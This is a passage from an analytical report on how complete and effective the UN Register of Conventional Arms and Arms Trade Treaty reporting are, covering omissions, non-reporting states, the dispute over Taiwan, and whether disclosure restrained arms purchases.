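A more recent test compares a return with independent records. In its return on 2022, the United States reported delivering 44 combat aircraft to seven countries. Wezeman and Wezeman checked this against SIPRI's database, which draws on other public reports, and found at least 17 more: 12 for Qatar, four for South Korea and one for India. The return therefore included at most

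44 / (44 + 17) = 44 / 61 ≈ 72%

of the combat aircraft that the United States delivered that year. The true share would be lower if SIPRI also missed some.

Qatar did not report on 2022, so there was no importer's entry to check for the largest omission. The United States still counted as a participant for that year, so a participation table would not show that anything was missing. Concealment is unlikely because the deliveries were already public. An administrative error or a disagreement about dates or definitions seems more plausible.

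One category in one return is weak evidence about the rest. But the American share is so large that if the whole US return omitted 28% of deliveries and the buyers did not report them either, coverage of the world's arms trade would fall by about 12 percentage points. Wezeman and Wezeman write that some returns have had significant gaps throughout the register's history.

### What a correct total can hide

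A bare total is least informative when the category is broad. The warship category has a minimum size but no maximum, so a 750-tonne patrol ship and a 45,000-tonne aircraft carrier each appear as "1", although the carrier can launch air attacks far from home.

For example, Holtom and colleagues point out that Russia's return for 2021 listed 12 combat aircraft for Vietnam without naming the type. The aircraft could have been either heavy long-range fighters or light jets suited mainly to training. Belarus, by contrast, reported that the four aircraft it sent to Serbia that year were MiG-29s, whose capabilities any air force can look up.

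Governments have become more open about the types of weapons they trade, though unevenly. France began to describe its exports in 1996 and the United Kingdom in 1997. By then 22 of the 26 states that reported exports gave some detail, according to Chalmers and Greene, but China, Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States did not. A quarter of a century later China and Russia were still giving only totals for their exports. In 2025 the latest expert group recommended that states name the designation, model or type of the weapons they report, according to *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (2026), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It is too early to tell whether China or Russia will follow that advice.

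### Compulsory reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty

Reporting to the register is voluntary, but that may not fully explain its gaps. The Arms Trade Treaty makes reporting a legal duty, and its record is better but far from complete. By August 2026 its parties had sent 69% of the reports due for 2024 and 61% of those due for 2025, according to Nijs. For 2015, the first year, the figure was 87%.

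These percentages exaggerate the decline, because governments have had ten years to send in late reports on 2015. Nijs also gives the rate at the first annual conference after each deadline, which is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the rate fell from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017 and has stayed between 54% and 64% since, with no figure for 2019. *The 2026 Report* (2026) from ATT Monitor, a civil-society project that tracks the treaty, describes the overall rate for 2024 as the lowest so far, but in Nijs's first-conference figures 2024 had the highest rate since 2015.

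In October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett counted 23 parties that had never reported, out of 113 that owed at least one report. Seventeen of the 23 were least developed countries or small island states, which fits the explanation that small administrations struggle with the work even when reporting is a legal duty.

The treaty's higher reporting rate could also be a selection effect, since states that favour openness are more likely to join. We can check this against the register, because reporting to it is voluntary for both parties and non-parties. In Stohl and Bramlett's lists, 62 treaty parties, just over half of the total, sent the register a return on 2024, compared with only six of the roughly 80 UN members outside the treaty. The tick box explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it. The legal duty may have had some effect of its own, particularly on small arms, where UNIDIR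 credits it with a significant rise in the number of states reporting each year.

Parties to the treaty can also restrict their reports to the secretariat and other parties. The share of reports restricted this way rose from 8% for 2015 to 35% for 2020, then settled at around 30%. As of October 2025, the treaty had 72 reports on 2024 and the register had 68, but only 50 of the treaty reports were public, so the voluntary register had made more governments' figures public than the compulsory treaty. Ten states, including China and Brazil, restricted their treaty reports on 2024 while reporting publicly to the register. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some of them want to keep small arms exports private, since states must report those under the treaty but are only invited to under the register.

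Public treaty reports also have gaps. Fifteen of the 50 reports covering 2024 withheld information for commercial or security reasons, which the treaty allows. Poland left out its donations to Ukraine, and the Netherlands did not say how many F-16 fighters it had sent there. Iceland gave the number of weapons it traded but not the countries it traded with. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, judged that only 23% of the parties had published a report on 2024 detailed enough to count as "meaningfully transparent".

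## Whether the most worrying transfers went unreported

Returns that cover 90% of the arms trade could still leave out the deals that matter most. Critics of the register can put this worry as a short argument:

1. The most dangerous transfers go to states with hostile neighbours.
2. Those states are the least likely to send returns.
3. Exporters' returns do not make up for their silence.
4. The register is therefore weakest where information would be most useful.

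Wezeman came close to making this argument in 2003, when he pointed out that many reporting states were in "safe" regions such as Europe, the Caribbean and the Pacific. SIPRI likewise found that participation in reporting for 2017 was particularly low in regions with tension and conflict. If the argument is sound, the register has a serious selection effect, in which states report because they have little to fear and a large number of returns mainly shows that many countries are in peaceful regions.

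### Which transfers are dangerous

There is no agreed list of dangerous transfers, and people often recognise them only afterwards. The standard example is the arming of Iraq in the 1980s. At the time, Iraq's suppliers saw it as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran. According to Wezeman, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait did too, and Gulf money paid for some of the shipments. If the register had existed then, even complete reports might not have alarmed anyone.

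The size of a delivery is also a poor guide to how worrying it is. The largest tank imports of the register's first decade were those that Greece (897) and Turkey (966) reported in its early years. But Greece had 1,735 tanks in 1996, down from 1,879 in 1991, because it was also getting rid of old ones. In parts of West Africa, small arms may be the greater danger. Wezeman argues that 10,000 rifles held by an aggressive government with links to rebels next door could destabilise a country there, but would make little difference between India and Pakistan.

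Large purchases of heavy weapons by states with hostile neighbours are still a reasonable place to look for worrying transfers, because a wrong guess about a rival's forces could do the most harm there. SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before. Pakistan took part in two of them, against India and Afghanistan. Iran fought Israel and the United States, and North Korea fought on Russia's side against Ukraine. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea have poor reporting records, although India, Russia, Ukraine and the United States have reported for most of the register's existence.

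### Which large buyers do not report

Four of the ten largest arms importers of 2018–22 sent no return on 2022. Wezeman and Wezeman give their records:

| Importer | Returns sent by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | None |
| Egypt | One, on 1992 |
| Qatar | Three |
| Pakistan | 22, the last on 2015 |

Three of the four are in the Middle East, the region whose arms purchases prompted the register. Only two of the 70 states that reported in 2023 were Middle Eastern. SIPRI found in September 2015 that Turkey was the only state in the region to have reported on 2014. Israel, which used to report every year, had stopped by 2013.

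Qatar's return for 2013 contained no figures, only a statement that the country "is not seeking to stockpile weapons in quantities surplus to its needs". In 2013 and 2014 Qatar announced arms programmes significantly larger than any it had undertaken before.

A shortage of staff explains many missing nil returns, but it does not convincingly explain why rich states with large defence ministries failed to report. Exporters' returns list many deliveries to these states, so they had imports to declare.

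The pattern is less clear outside the Middle East. India and Pakistan both reported every year in the 1990s despite their conflict over Kashmir. Greece and Turkey, also rivals, reported the tank deliveries mentioned above. In *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, Chalmers and Greene (1999) found that Latin American states were more likely to report if they took part in the arms trade. They found the reverse in sub-Saharan Africa, where almost none of the importers reported.

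A country with a hostile neighbour may therefore still report its arms transfers, but it can also stop, as Pakistan did. Pakistan is unlikely to have stopped because it objected to the register's basic design, which it had tolerated for more than 20 years. SIPRI notes that India's returns also left out large numbers of Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft that India assembled from kits or built under licence, so even when both countries reported, Pakistan could not have used the register to work out how fast India was arming.

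These states have faced few consequences for not reporting. In the late 1990s the Netherlands tried to persuade other exporters to consider a buyer's reporting record when licensing arms sales. Exporters agreed that it could be one factor among many, but none made it a condition. In 2001 the Dutch government did refuse Egypt an export licence partly because Egypt did not report. The licence was for ammunition belt links, according to Wezeman.

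### The Arab League's objection

Most members of the Arab League say they do not report because the register leaves out weapons of mass destruction. The objection is mainly about Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it. If every state in the region reported, the register would list Egypt's imported tanks but not any nuclear warheads Israel has. It would also miss much of Israel's conventional arsenal, because Israel builds many of its own weapons. Arab governments can fairly say that this would give a lopsided picture of the region's weapons.

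Western governments reply that other negotiations deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that adding them could wreck the register. The disagreement has still harmed the register. In 1997 an expert group nearly agreed to extend it to smaller artillery, warships and missiles. Chalmers and Greene report that Egypt blocked the deal by insisting that weapons of mass destruction be added too, although Egypt had not sent a return since the register's first year.

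Israel called for wider participation in "problematic regions such as the Middle East" and said it would not add figures on its holdings or domestic production until that happened. It made this statement in an attachment to its return in June 2007, according to *Arms Trade Dips But Still Brisk in 2006*, an article from the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group.

Wezeman doubts that the Arab League's stated reason for not reporting, the Register's exclusion of weapons of mass destruction, is always the real one. Most of the League's members reported nothing even in the first year, before that exclusion had become a major issue. He suspects that if the UN added those weapons, states such as Saudi Arabia might find another reason not to report.

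The doubt is better founded for some members than for others. Many Arab governments expected the UN to deal with their complaint in an early review. Egypt's behaviour fits that expectation: it reported once and stopped when the register did not change. Saudi Arabia voted for the register in 1991 and then never used it. Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates voted in 1998 for a resolution supporting the register but were among the large importers that sent no return that year. Jordan and Lebanon have reported despite the objection. Only a register that included nuclear weapons could settle the question, and none is expected.

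### China, the United States and Taiwan

China stopped reporting for nine years because of another government's report to the Register. Beijing regards Taiwan as a Chinese province and objects to anything that treats it as a state. It had put the Taiwan issue ahead of arms control before. After President George H. W. Bush decided in 1992 to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, China refused to attend talks on restricting arms sales to the Middle East, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms*.

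In 1996 the United States began listing its deliveries to Taiwan in its returns. China protested in 1997 and asked for the entries to be deleted, but it still sent a return that year. A footnote in the next US return listed 60 F-16s, 30 tanks, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles that Taiwan had received in 1997. In early November 1998 China announced at the UN that it was withdrawing from the Register. Its delegate, Li Changhe, called the listing "a violation of China's sovereignty" (Deen 1998, *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan*).

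France had avoided the quarrel by leaving Taiwan out of its returns. Chalmers and Greene cite an estimate that France delivered 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates to Taiwan in 1997, which together with the fighters' missiles made up 62% of French arms exports that year. France reported none of these weapons, and neither did Taiwan, because it is not a UN member and the UN does not ask it to report. By SIPRI's figures, Taiwan was the world's largest arms importer in 1997.

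Chalmers and Greene saw a strong case for listing arms sales to Taiwan, since the Taiwan Strait was one of the most likely places for a war. But they concluded that if suppliers had to choose between listing those sales and China's participation, they should choose China's participation and publish the Taiwan figures elsewhere. The United States eventually took a similar course, agreeing in the summer of 2006 to leave Taiwan out of future returns. *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007) announced on 3 September that China would report again because "the country concerned" had stopped listing Taiwan. China submitted its return for 2006 in late 2007, leaving a gap in its reporting for transfers from 1997 to 2005.

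Before China returned to the Register, Wezeman had wondered whether Taiwan was its only reason for staying away, since China had not come back even after the United States changed its wording to "the Chinese province of Taiwan". The timing of China's return supports the official explanation, though perhaps not completely, because on the same day China also promised to start reporting its military spending to the UN and may have wanted to look more open in general.

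US arms sales to Taiwan were public even when the register left them out. The Pentagon notifies Congress of large arms sales, and *Taiwan*, a report for Congress (Kan 2006), covered the major US sales to the island since 1990. Its November 2006 update appeared months after the United States had agreed to drop Taiwan from its returns. China could read about the weapons either way, but it objected to their appearance in a UN document. Dropping them brought China back to reporting, but it left the register without American arms deliveries to one side of a dangerous dispute.

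### What exporters' returns show about silent buyers

The best reply to the selection argument is that a buyer cannot keep a purchase out of the register if the seller reports it. Chalmers and Greene wrote in 1997 that suppliers' returns gave "a reasonably accurate picture" of what the Middle East was importing. Returns sent that year listed 1,463 armoured combat vehicles and 28 combat aircraft for the region, besides the tanks already mentioned. A year later the United Kingdom reported sending Saudi Arabia 36 Tornado and 20 Hawk aircraft. Those 56 aircraft are on the public record even though Saudi Arabia has never sent a return.

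Later returns look similar. In the Middle East, only Israel and Iran reported on 1998, but the Arms Control Association's *Fewer Countries Submit Arms Trade Data to UN Register* found that five Western exporters listed exports of 1,423 weapons to the region. Boese, in *Global Arms Exports Soar in 2007*, gives a total of 4,863 weapons for the Middle East and North Africa in 2007, but that total is large mainly because it includes 3,000 rockets that Turkey sent to the United Arab Emirates.

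Exporters' returns also have errors, and some of the worst concern silent buyers. SIPRI compared the American and British returns on 2013 and 2014 with other public records and found several:

| Buyer | What the exporter's return said | What other sources showed |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20 US F-16s delivered in 2013 | Eight delivered, and 12 held back until 2015 |
| Egypt | No US missile ships | Two handed over in 2013 |
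| Oman | No US combat aircraft in 2014 | 12 F-16s delivered |
| Oman | No British frigates in 2013 or 2014 | Three delivered |
| Saudi Arabia | Eight British Typhoon fighters in 2014 | 11 delivered, according to the manufacturer |

The F-16 entry for Egypt could have caused the kind of mistake the register was supposed to correct. The United States had suspended most military aid to Egypt, so a neighbour that trusted the return would have credited the Egyptian air force with 12 fighters it did not yet have.

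A return from the buyer can expose such errors. For 1997, Cameroon reported six Impala combat aircraft from South Africa, but South Africa had listed only two. South Africa checked its records, found the mistake and sent the UN a correction. Egypt, Oman and Saudi Arabia sent no returns that could have prompted the same check. The Register therefore lacks their own figures, and other governments' figures about them are less reliable.

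SIPRI's check also gives a rough idea of how many transfers exporters leave out of their returns. It looked at 50 transfers for which both governments had sent returns, and in 39 of them one government had not listed the transfer. If exporters were responsible for half of these omissions, they left out about 20 of the 50 transfers, or 40%. The true figure could be well above or below that, because governments define transfers differently and SIPRI had an incomplete set of returns.

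A seller's failure to report can matter as much as a buyer's. According to Boese, Jordan's return for 2007 listed 1,650 mortars from China and 182 portable anti-aircraft launchers from Russia, but neither exporter reported them. If Jordan had not filed a report, like most of its neighbours, these weapons would not have been in the register. Boese does not know whether the exporters left them out on purpose. Time reported in 2006 that US experts believed some governments deliberately declared less than they sold, but it gave no examples that would show how common this was.

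Some buyers also seem to have waited to see what their suppliers disclosed. Chalmers and Greene noticed that Iran's returns in the 1990s were late and always exactly matched what its suppliers had already reported. Iran counted as a participant in those years, but its neighbours learned nothing new from its returns. It sent its last known return in 1999.

### Weapons for the war in Ukraine

Since 2022, governments on both sides of the war in Ukraine have held back information about arms deliveries, for different reasons. Ukraine's supporters did not want to help Russia work out what weapons Ukrainian forces had. Holtom and colleagues noted in late 2022 that France, Japan, Portugal and Spain had announced military aid without giving official details. Germany also withheld details at first, but later published a regularly updated list on a government website. Some treaty reports covering 2024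 still left out such details.

These omissions concern the country that SIPRI (2026) estimates was the world's largest importer of major arms in 2021–25, with 9.7% of the total. But they are weak evidence that the register failed. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is most severe in wartime, when an accurate list of weapons could help the enemy choose targets, and by then neither side needs a return to learn that the other is hostile. Returns would have been more useful in the years before the invasion, when Russia and Ukraine both took part in the register.

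Russia's return on 2022, which would have given official numbers, was still missing at the end of 2023, but outsiders could see the trend in Russian arms exports and the main customers without it. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Arms Exports Fall 64% in 5 Years* (2026), SIPRI estimated that Russia's share of world exports fell from 21% in 2016–20 to 6.8% in 2021–25, and that India, China and Belarus took 74% of what it sold.

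The missing return would also have covered Russia's imports, which were more sensitive. Iran began supplying Russia with attack drones in 2022, and North Korea, which has shunned the register from the start, has since sent artillery shells, guns and ballistic missiles. Without Russia's return, the 2022 drone deliveries could have entered the register only if Iran had resumed reporting after more than 20 years, and there is no sign that it did.

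Even governments willing to report might have left much of this out of their returns. The register does not cover shells, and a drone that flies into its target does not fit neatly into the categories for aircraft or missiles. The North Korean ballistic missiles clearly belong in a return, but Security Council sanctions that Russia voted for forbid North Korea to export arms, so Russia would be admitting its part in a violation by listing them. Investigators have instead identified Iranian drones and North Korean missiles from wreckage in Ukraine.

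### Armed groups, diversions and exempt weapons

Other transfers would be missing even if every government sent a complete and honest return. The register covers transfers between states, so weapons that a government gives to rebels fall outside it. Chronicle India's *Trends in International Arms Transfers (2021-2025)*, a summary of SIPRI's data, counts four non-state armed groups among the recipients of major arms in that period. Governments that arm rebels usually want to be able to deny it and would probably not report the deliveries even if the form allowed it.

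Weapons can also go to someone else after the declared buyer receives them. Ukraine's report for 2007 listed tanks and artillery for Kenya. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying more weapons on the same route, and investigators found that at least some of the arms declared for Kenya had gone to what is now South Sudan. The entry accurately recorded the official sale but not who ended up with the weapons.

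Some transfers are exempt because the register's categories do not cover the weapons involved. Russia delivered Tor-M1 air defence systems to Iran around 2006, when tension over Iran's nuclear programme was high. The delivery was public knowledge, but the Arms Control Association notes that Russia did not have to report it because the only ground-to-air missiles the register covers are portable ones.

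### Unreported and unknown transfers

A transfer can be missing from the register without being secret. The cases above combine the two in different ways:

| Transfer | In the buyer's return? | In the seller's return? | Known from other sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornados to Saudi Arabia, 1997 | No | Yes | Yes |
| French frigates to Taiwan, 1997 | UN does not ask Taiwan | No | Yes |
| US F-16s to Oman, 2014 | No | No | Yes |
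| Chinese mortars to Jordan, 2007 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Russian Tor-M1 systems to Iran | Exempt | Exempt | Yes |
| Iranian drones to Russia, 2022 | No | No sign of it | Yes |

Most of these deals are known from other sources, partly because a transfer could be listed only if someone found out about it. The table therefore cannot show how many deals nobody noticed.

In the 1990s, Chalmers and Greene compared the Register with SIPRI's yearbook and found that each year's returns included more than 50 deals missing from the yearbook. Many involved tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers, which are harder for outsiders to spot than ships or aircraft. Some were missing only because SIPRI was cautious about unconfirmed reports. But if researchers overlooked deals that governments were willing to publish, they probably also overlooked some that both buyer and seller wanted to hide. Commercial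 satellite images and social media have since made large weapons harder to hide, though a shipment of used artillery between two closed governments could still escape notice.

Such deals are probably a small share of the world's arms trade, because the largest exporters sell most of the weapons and usually report. This reasoning is somewhat circular, though, since SIPRI can calculate exporters' shares only from the deliveries it knows about. Even a deal that barely changes world totals, such as one for a hundred second-hand armoured vehicles, could decide a war between two poor countries.

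The selection argument is therefore right about which Middle Eastern governments report, but mostly wrong if it means that the region's purchases are hidden. It holds best where the seller also has a reason not to report, as with North Korea's missiles, or where governments have agreed to leave a buyer out, as with Taiwan. More often, a government that doesn't report buys from an exporter that does, so its rivals can find at least a rough figure. Iran can learn from a British return that Saudi Arabia has bought 36 Tornados, but not whether Saudi Arabia is willing to answer questions about them.

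## Whether states bought fewer weapons

The register could have restrained arms purchases by reassuring governments that feared their neighbours, or by embarrassing governments that did not want a purchase or sale listed publicly. If either effect was common, it should show up in the record of what states bought.

### World arms transfers since the 1980s

SIPRI measures the arms trade in its own unit, the trend-indicator value. As Wezeman, Kuimova and Wezeman explain in *Developments in arms transfers, 2016–20*, SIPRI gives each type of weapon a value that represents the military resources it transfers, and multiplies this by the number delivered in a year. If a new fighter were worth 50 points, a delivery of ten would add 500 to the total. Second-hand fighters would add less. The value does not depend on price, so a gift counts as much as a sale and inflation does not raise the total. The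 measure is broader than the register because it includes radars, engines, air defence systems and weapons that buyers build under licence.

Deliveries vary a lot from year to year, so SIPRI usually compares five-year periods. The table sets the peak of 1981–85 at 100. The figures up to 2016–20 follow from percentages that Wezeman and colleagues give. The figure for 2021–25 is based on *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), which found that the volume was 9.2% higher than in 2016–20. All the figures are approximate because SIPRI revises its data every year.

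| Period | Volume of transfers (1981–85 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1981–85 | 100 |
| 2001–05 | 46 |
| 2006–10 | 58 |
| 2011–15 | 65 |
| 2016–20 | 65 |
| 2021–25 | 71 |

In 2001–05, around the time when the most states were reporting, arms transfers were less than half their peak. They grew again as participation in the register fell. On its own, this pattern might suggest that the register restrained purchases.

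But the decline started too early for the register to have caused it. Transfers were already falling in the late 1980s, and the steepest drop came between 1989 and 1995. Governments sent their first returns in April 1993 and the UN published them that autumn, so much of the drop came before anyone could have read them. The decline also has more obvious causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had supplied 80–90% of the arms trade by value during the Cold War, according to SIPRI, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The Iran–Iraq war, which had created a huge demand for weapons, ended in 1988.

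Lower participation after 2001 is an equally poor explanation for the recovery. Most of the returns that disappeared were nil returns, and states with nothing to report could hardly have raised the world total by no longer filing.

The latest rise doesn't count against the register either, because Ukraine accounts for all of it. If the world total for 2016–20 is 100, the total for 2021–25 is 109.2. Ukraine received 9.7% of the later total, or about 10.6 points, compared with 0.1 points in the earlier period. Transfers to all other states fell by about 1%. Ukraine needed the weapons because Russia had invaded it, and it could not have been persuaded to make do with fewer by anything states reported to the register.

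The size of the rise also depends on which years one compares. SIPRI's *International arms transfers* for 2020–24 reports a 0.6% fall from 2015–19. Comparing 2021–25 with 2016–20 instead gives the 9.2% rise, partly because 2020, an unusually weak year, is then in the earlier period. The same chapter attributes 15 years of fairly stable volumes mainly to long procurement cycles, growing domestic production and tight budgets.

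Even the effects of very large shocks are hard to detect in world totals of arms transfers. Transfers in 2020 were 20% below the average for 2011–19, but Wezeman and colleagues could not say how much of the drop the Covid-19 pandemic had caused. American exports in 2020 were higher than in three of the previous nine years, French exports were higher than in five of them, and no government was publicly known to have cancelled or heavily cut a major export contract because of the economic downturn. Reporting to the Register probably had a much smaller effect than the pandemic, which closed factories, so world totals are unlikely to reveal it.

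### Comparing states that report with states that do not

A statistical study of individual states could give better evidence. A web search found no study that measured the effect of reporting on arms imports, arms races or war, but it did not cover scholarly databases, so one may exist. The search found only descriptive work, which was also incomplete. SIPRI (2020) noted that no research institute had compared reporting rates across all the main arms trade instruments for many years.

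The easiest study would compare the average imports of states that report with those of states that don't. It would probably give the wrong answer. Suppose that the register has no effect at all, and that 60 peaceful states each import 10 units of arms a year while 40 states with hostile neighbours each import 50. If 80% of the peaceful states report but only 30% of the others do, the averages are:

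States that report: (48 × 10 + 12 × 50) / 60 = 18

States that do not: (12 × 10 + 28 × 50) / 40 = 38

The states that report buy less than half as much, although reporting has changed nothing.

Comparing changes in imports instead of levels can lead to the opposite error, concluding that reporting leads to arms build-ups. Imports by European states, most of which report, more than trebled between 2016–20 and 2021–25, while imports by Middle Eastern states, few of which report, fell by 13%. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and fear of Russia elsewhere in Europe, caused most of Europe's increase.

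Individual countries don't show a clear pattern either. For years, Japan and Brazil gave the register more information than it required, including data on their military holdings. Their arms imports rose by 76% and 150% between the same two periods, according to George and colleagues. Of the four large buyers that sent no report for 2022, Qatar and Pakistan increased their imports by 106% and 66%, while Saudi Arabia and Egypt reduced theirs by 31% and 51%.

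A better study would follow the same states over time. It would take the change in a state's imports after it began reporting and subtract the change in similar states that did not begin reporting then. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as a peaceful location, but not of things that change when reporting does. A peace agreement may lead a government both to start reporting and to cut its imports, and a government that has decided to rearm may stop reporting before its imports rise. Qatar left the figures out of its return just as its largest arms programmes began, but that timing does not show that reporting had restrained it.

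The study would also have to examine rivals' purchases, because returns might restrain the reporting state by embarrassing it or restrain its rivals by reassuring them. Researchers would therefore need to study pairs of states and ask, for example, whether Pakistan bought less after reading India's returns. They would have to count home-built weapons as well as imports. They would also have to allow for exporters' returns, which disclose many purchases by states that never report. If disclosure does restrain buyers, it may have restrained some of these states too, so comparing them with states that report could understate the effect.

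The best evidence would come from states that started or stopped reporting for reasons unrelated to their arms purchases. China comes close. It stopped in 1998, mainly because the United States was listing arms exports to Taiwan in its own reports. But China is a single case, and it was modernising its forces at the time. Its neighbours also lost little information when it stopped, because Russia, one of its main suppliers, went on reporting.

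The tick box on the Arms Trade Treaty's form offers another possible test, because it raised participation by reducing paperwork. However, the states that tick it already report under the treaty, and there are only a few years of data. The UN could run a cleaner test by choosing at random which governments get reporting training first, then comparing their later purchases with those of governments still waiting. Even this might reveal little, because many of the states that need the training seldom buy major weapons.

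### The Greek and Turkish tanks

Any such study would also need a way to recognise a build-up, and import figures are not enough. Wezeman shows this by comparing Greek and Turkish tank imports in the early 1990s with the number of tanks each country held according to *The Military Balance*, a yearbook of the world's armed forces.

| | Greece | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks held in 1991 | 1,879 | 3,783 |
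| Tanks reported as imported | 897 | 966 |
| Total if the army had kept every tank | 2,776 | 4,749 |
| Tanks held in 1996 | 1,735 | 4,280 |
| Change from 1991 to 1996 | −144 | +497 |
| Implied number of tanks withdrawn | 1,041 | 469 |

Wezeman prints the Turkish increase as 487, but his own figures give 497. The last row is only a rough guide because it assumes that the two armies got no other tanks in those years and that the yearbook's estimates are accurate.

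Wezeman also dates the imports to 1991 and 1992, which cannot be right, since the first returns covered 1992. In those returns, which SIPRI reprinted, Greece listed 447 tanks and Turkey 427. The other 450 tanks for Greece and 539 for Turkey most likely arrived in 1993. A British minister told the House of Lords that NATO allies had given Greece 843 tanks and Turkey 837 by 20 October 1993 (Hansard 1993). Those figures fit a 1993 delivery, since they are well above the totals for 1992 and a little below Wezeman's.

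The deliveries resulted from the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which allowed NATO members with too many tanks to pass some to allies below their ceilings, who could then scrap older models. NATO called this "cascading". The original plan covered 2,578 tanks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Greece and Turkey were replacing old tanks under a treaty that capped the size of their forces, but their import figures alone would have looked like an arms race.

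People did misread the deliveries this way. While the transfers were under way, The Independent reported that 916 extra tanks were a 48.7% increase on the 1,879 Greece had started with. That would have been true only if Greece had kept all its old tanks, but by 1996 it had fewer tanks than before the transfers.

The import figures did not reveal Turkey's growing lead in tanks either. Greece and Turkey imported similar numbers, but Turkey had twice as many tanks as Greece in 1991 and about two and a half times as many in 1996. Greek planners therefore had more reason to worry than the figures suggested, although the replacement tanks may have made Greece's smaller force better than the old one.

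In its return for 1992, Greece noted that 100 Dutch Leopard tanks would replace an equal number of older ones. Turkey wrote only "Harmonization" beside 402 of the 427 tanks it listed, which would have meant little to anyone unfamiliar with the NATO programme. The exporters' returns did not clarify the transfers. The United States reported sending 492 tanks to Greece and 577 to Turkey that year, but the two recipients listed only 347 and 416 US tanks.

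Import figures therefore tend to overstate a build-up when a state is replacing old equipment. A neighbour that relied on them might buy more weapons than it needed, which the register was meant to discourage.

### Purchases in South East Asia

In South East Asia, by contrast, imports have fallen while arsenals may still be growing. George and colleagues found that the region's arms imports fell by 30% between 2016–20 and 2021–25. Yet SIPRI (2026) describes an "ongoing build-up of arms in many states" across Asia and Oceania, where total imports fell by 20%. An arsenal can grow even when imports fall. A navy that receives six frigates in one period and four in the next has imported a third fewer, but it still has four more frigates than before unless it retires some.

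The region is a useful test because some of its governments began reporting early. Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines all submitted reports for 1992, the register's first year. If taking part encouraged restraint, these states might have bought fewer weapons.

| Importer | Return on 1992? | Change in imports, 2016–20 to 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Yes | +73% |
| Indonesia | No | −4.1% |
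| Singapore | Yes | −27% |
| Thailand | No | −53% |

The Philippines and Singapore both reported from the start, but their imports moved in opposite directions. Imports fell most in Thailand, which did not report for 1992. Four countries are too few to prove much, and whether a government reported in 1993 is a crude measure of how open it has been since. Big orders also arrive in batches, so a country's imports can halve because it has just finished re-equipping its air force.

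George and colleagues explain the region's purchases without referring to transparency. Tension with China keeps demand for weapons generally strong, while imports fluctuate partly because some states are increasingly able to make their own. The Philippines had imported weapons and reported to the register from the beginning, and later bought much more. Its earlier openness evidently did not prevent this, though nobody can say whether it would have bought even more without the register.

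Buying fewer weapons did not prevent fighting either. Thailand's arms imports had more than halved by 2021–25, but in 2025 it fought Cambodia, using Swedish and American aircraft it already owned. Cambodia, which accounted for 0.1% of world arms imports, used Chinese rocket launchers.

### No test for a destabilising accumulation

Even if every state reported its holdings as well as its imports, governments would still have to agree on which build-ups were dangerous, and the General Assembly never gave them a test. A limit on imports would have flagged both Greece and Turkey, while a test based on the size of the tank force would have flagged only Turkey. A test based on the treaty's ceilings might have flagged neither, because the ceilings allowed for both countries' imports.

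Numbers also don't show what each side thinks of the other's weapons. During the Cold War the Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery than NATO. Wezeman notes that NATO did not regard this as excessively destabilising, because it thought it had better weapons, better-organised forces and the advantage of defending. Ukraine's imports rose more than a hundredfold between 2016–20 and 2021–25, which would exceed almost any numerical limit. The governments that armed it believed they were helping to stop an aggressor, while Russia saw the same deliveries as a threat.

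SIPRI concluded in 1993 that attempts to define an excessive and destabilising accumulation of arms had been futile, because governments' fears and circumstances differed too much. It suggested that states should instead raise particular worries with each other, using the returns as a starting point. If these talks went well, the UN could later set up formal panels like those that heard trade disputes. This was probably more realistic than looking for a universal formula, but it relied on individual governments to complain about one another's purchases.

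The five permanent members of the Security Council, which had been the five leading arms exporters for most of the 1980s, began talks on restraint in July 1991. They agreed on some categories of weapons to discuss, but not on whether to control orders or deliveries, or on how to identify a destabilising sale before it took place. Their arms manufacturers were also losing business at home as the Cold War ended, and wanted to export more. The talks failed because these governments disagreed, not because they lacked information. They knew what they themselves were selling, and they had just seen what Iraq did with its weapons.

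### Whether a register would have stopped the arming of Iraq

Iraq is the hardest test for the register, because governments created the register to prevent another arms buildup like Iraq's. A register would have made a difference in the 1980s only if someone had learned something new from it, objected, and been able to stop the sales to Iraq.

It is hard to find a government that met all three conditions. Iraq's suppliers included the Soviet Union, France, China, Brazil and Poland, and each knew what it was sending. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait turned out to have the most to fear from Iraq, but they were helping to pay for the weapons. Iran objected, but was already at war with Iraq and could not make the suppliers stop. SIPRI wrote that governments in the region and the major powers had known a significant amount about Iraq's arsenal but had done little to stop it growing.

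The returns would also have been poorly timed. Iraq's weapons looked useful to its neighbours while it was fighting Iran. They became much more threatening after the ceasefire of August 1988, although the ceasefire did not add any weapons. Iraq invaded Kuwait two years later. On the timetable of the register's first year, the UN would have published returns on 1987 and 1988 between the ceasefire and the invasion. Returns on 1989 would have come out in the autumn of 1990, after Iraqi troops had occupied Kuwait.

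The register might still have helped in Iraq's case. A supplier that knew its own sales may have known less about everyone else's, and official totals for the whole decade could have made the scale of the build-up harder to ignore. SIPRI also thought that other governments may have misjudged Iraq and lacked early warning because they had too little detail about its weapons. The register would have helped only a little with that, since states do not have to name a weapon's model in their returns.

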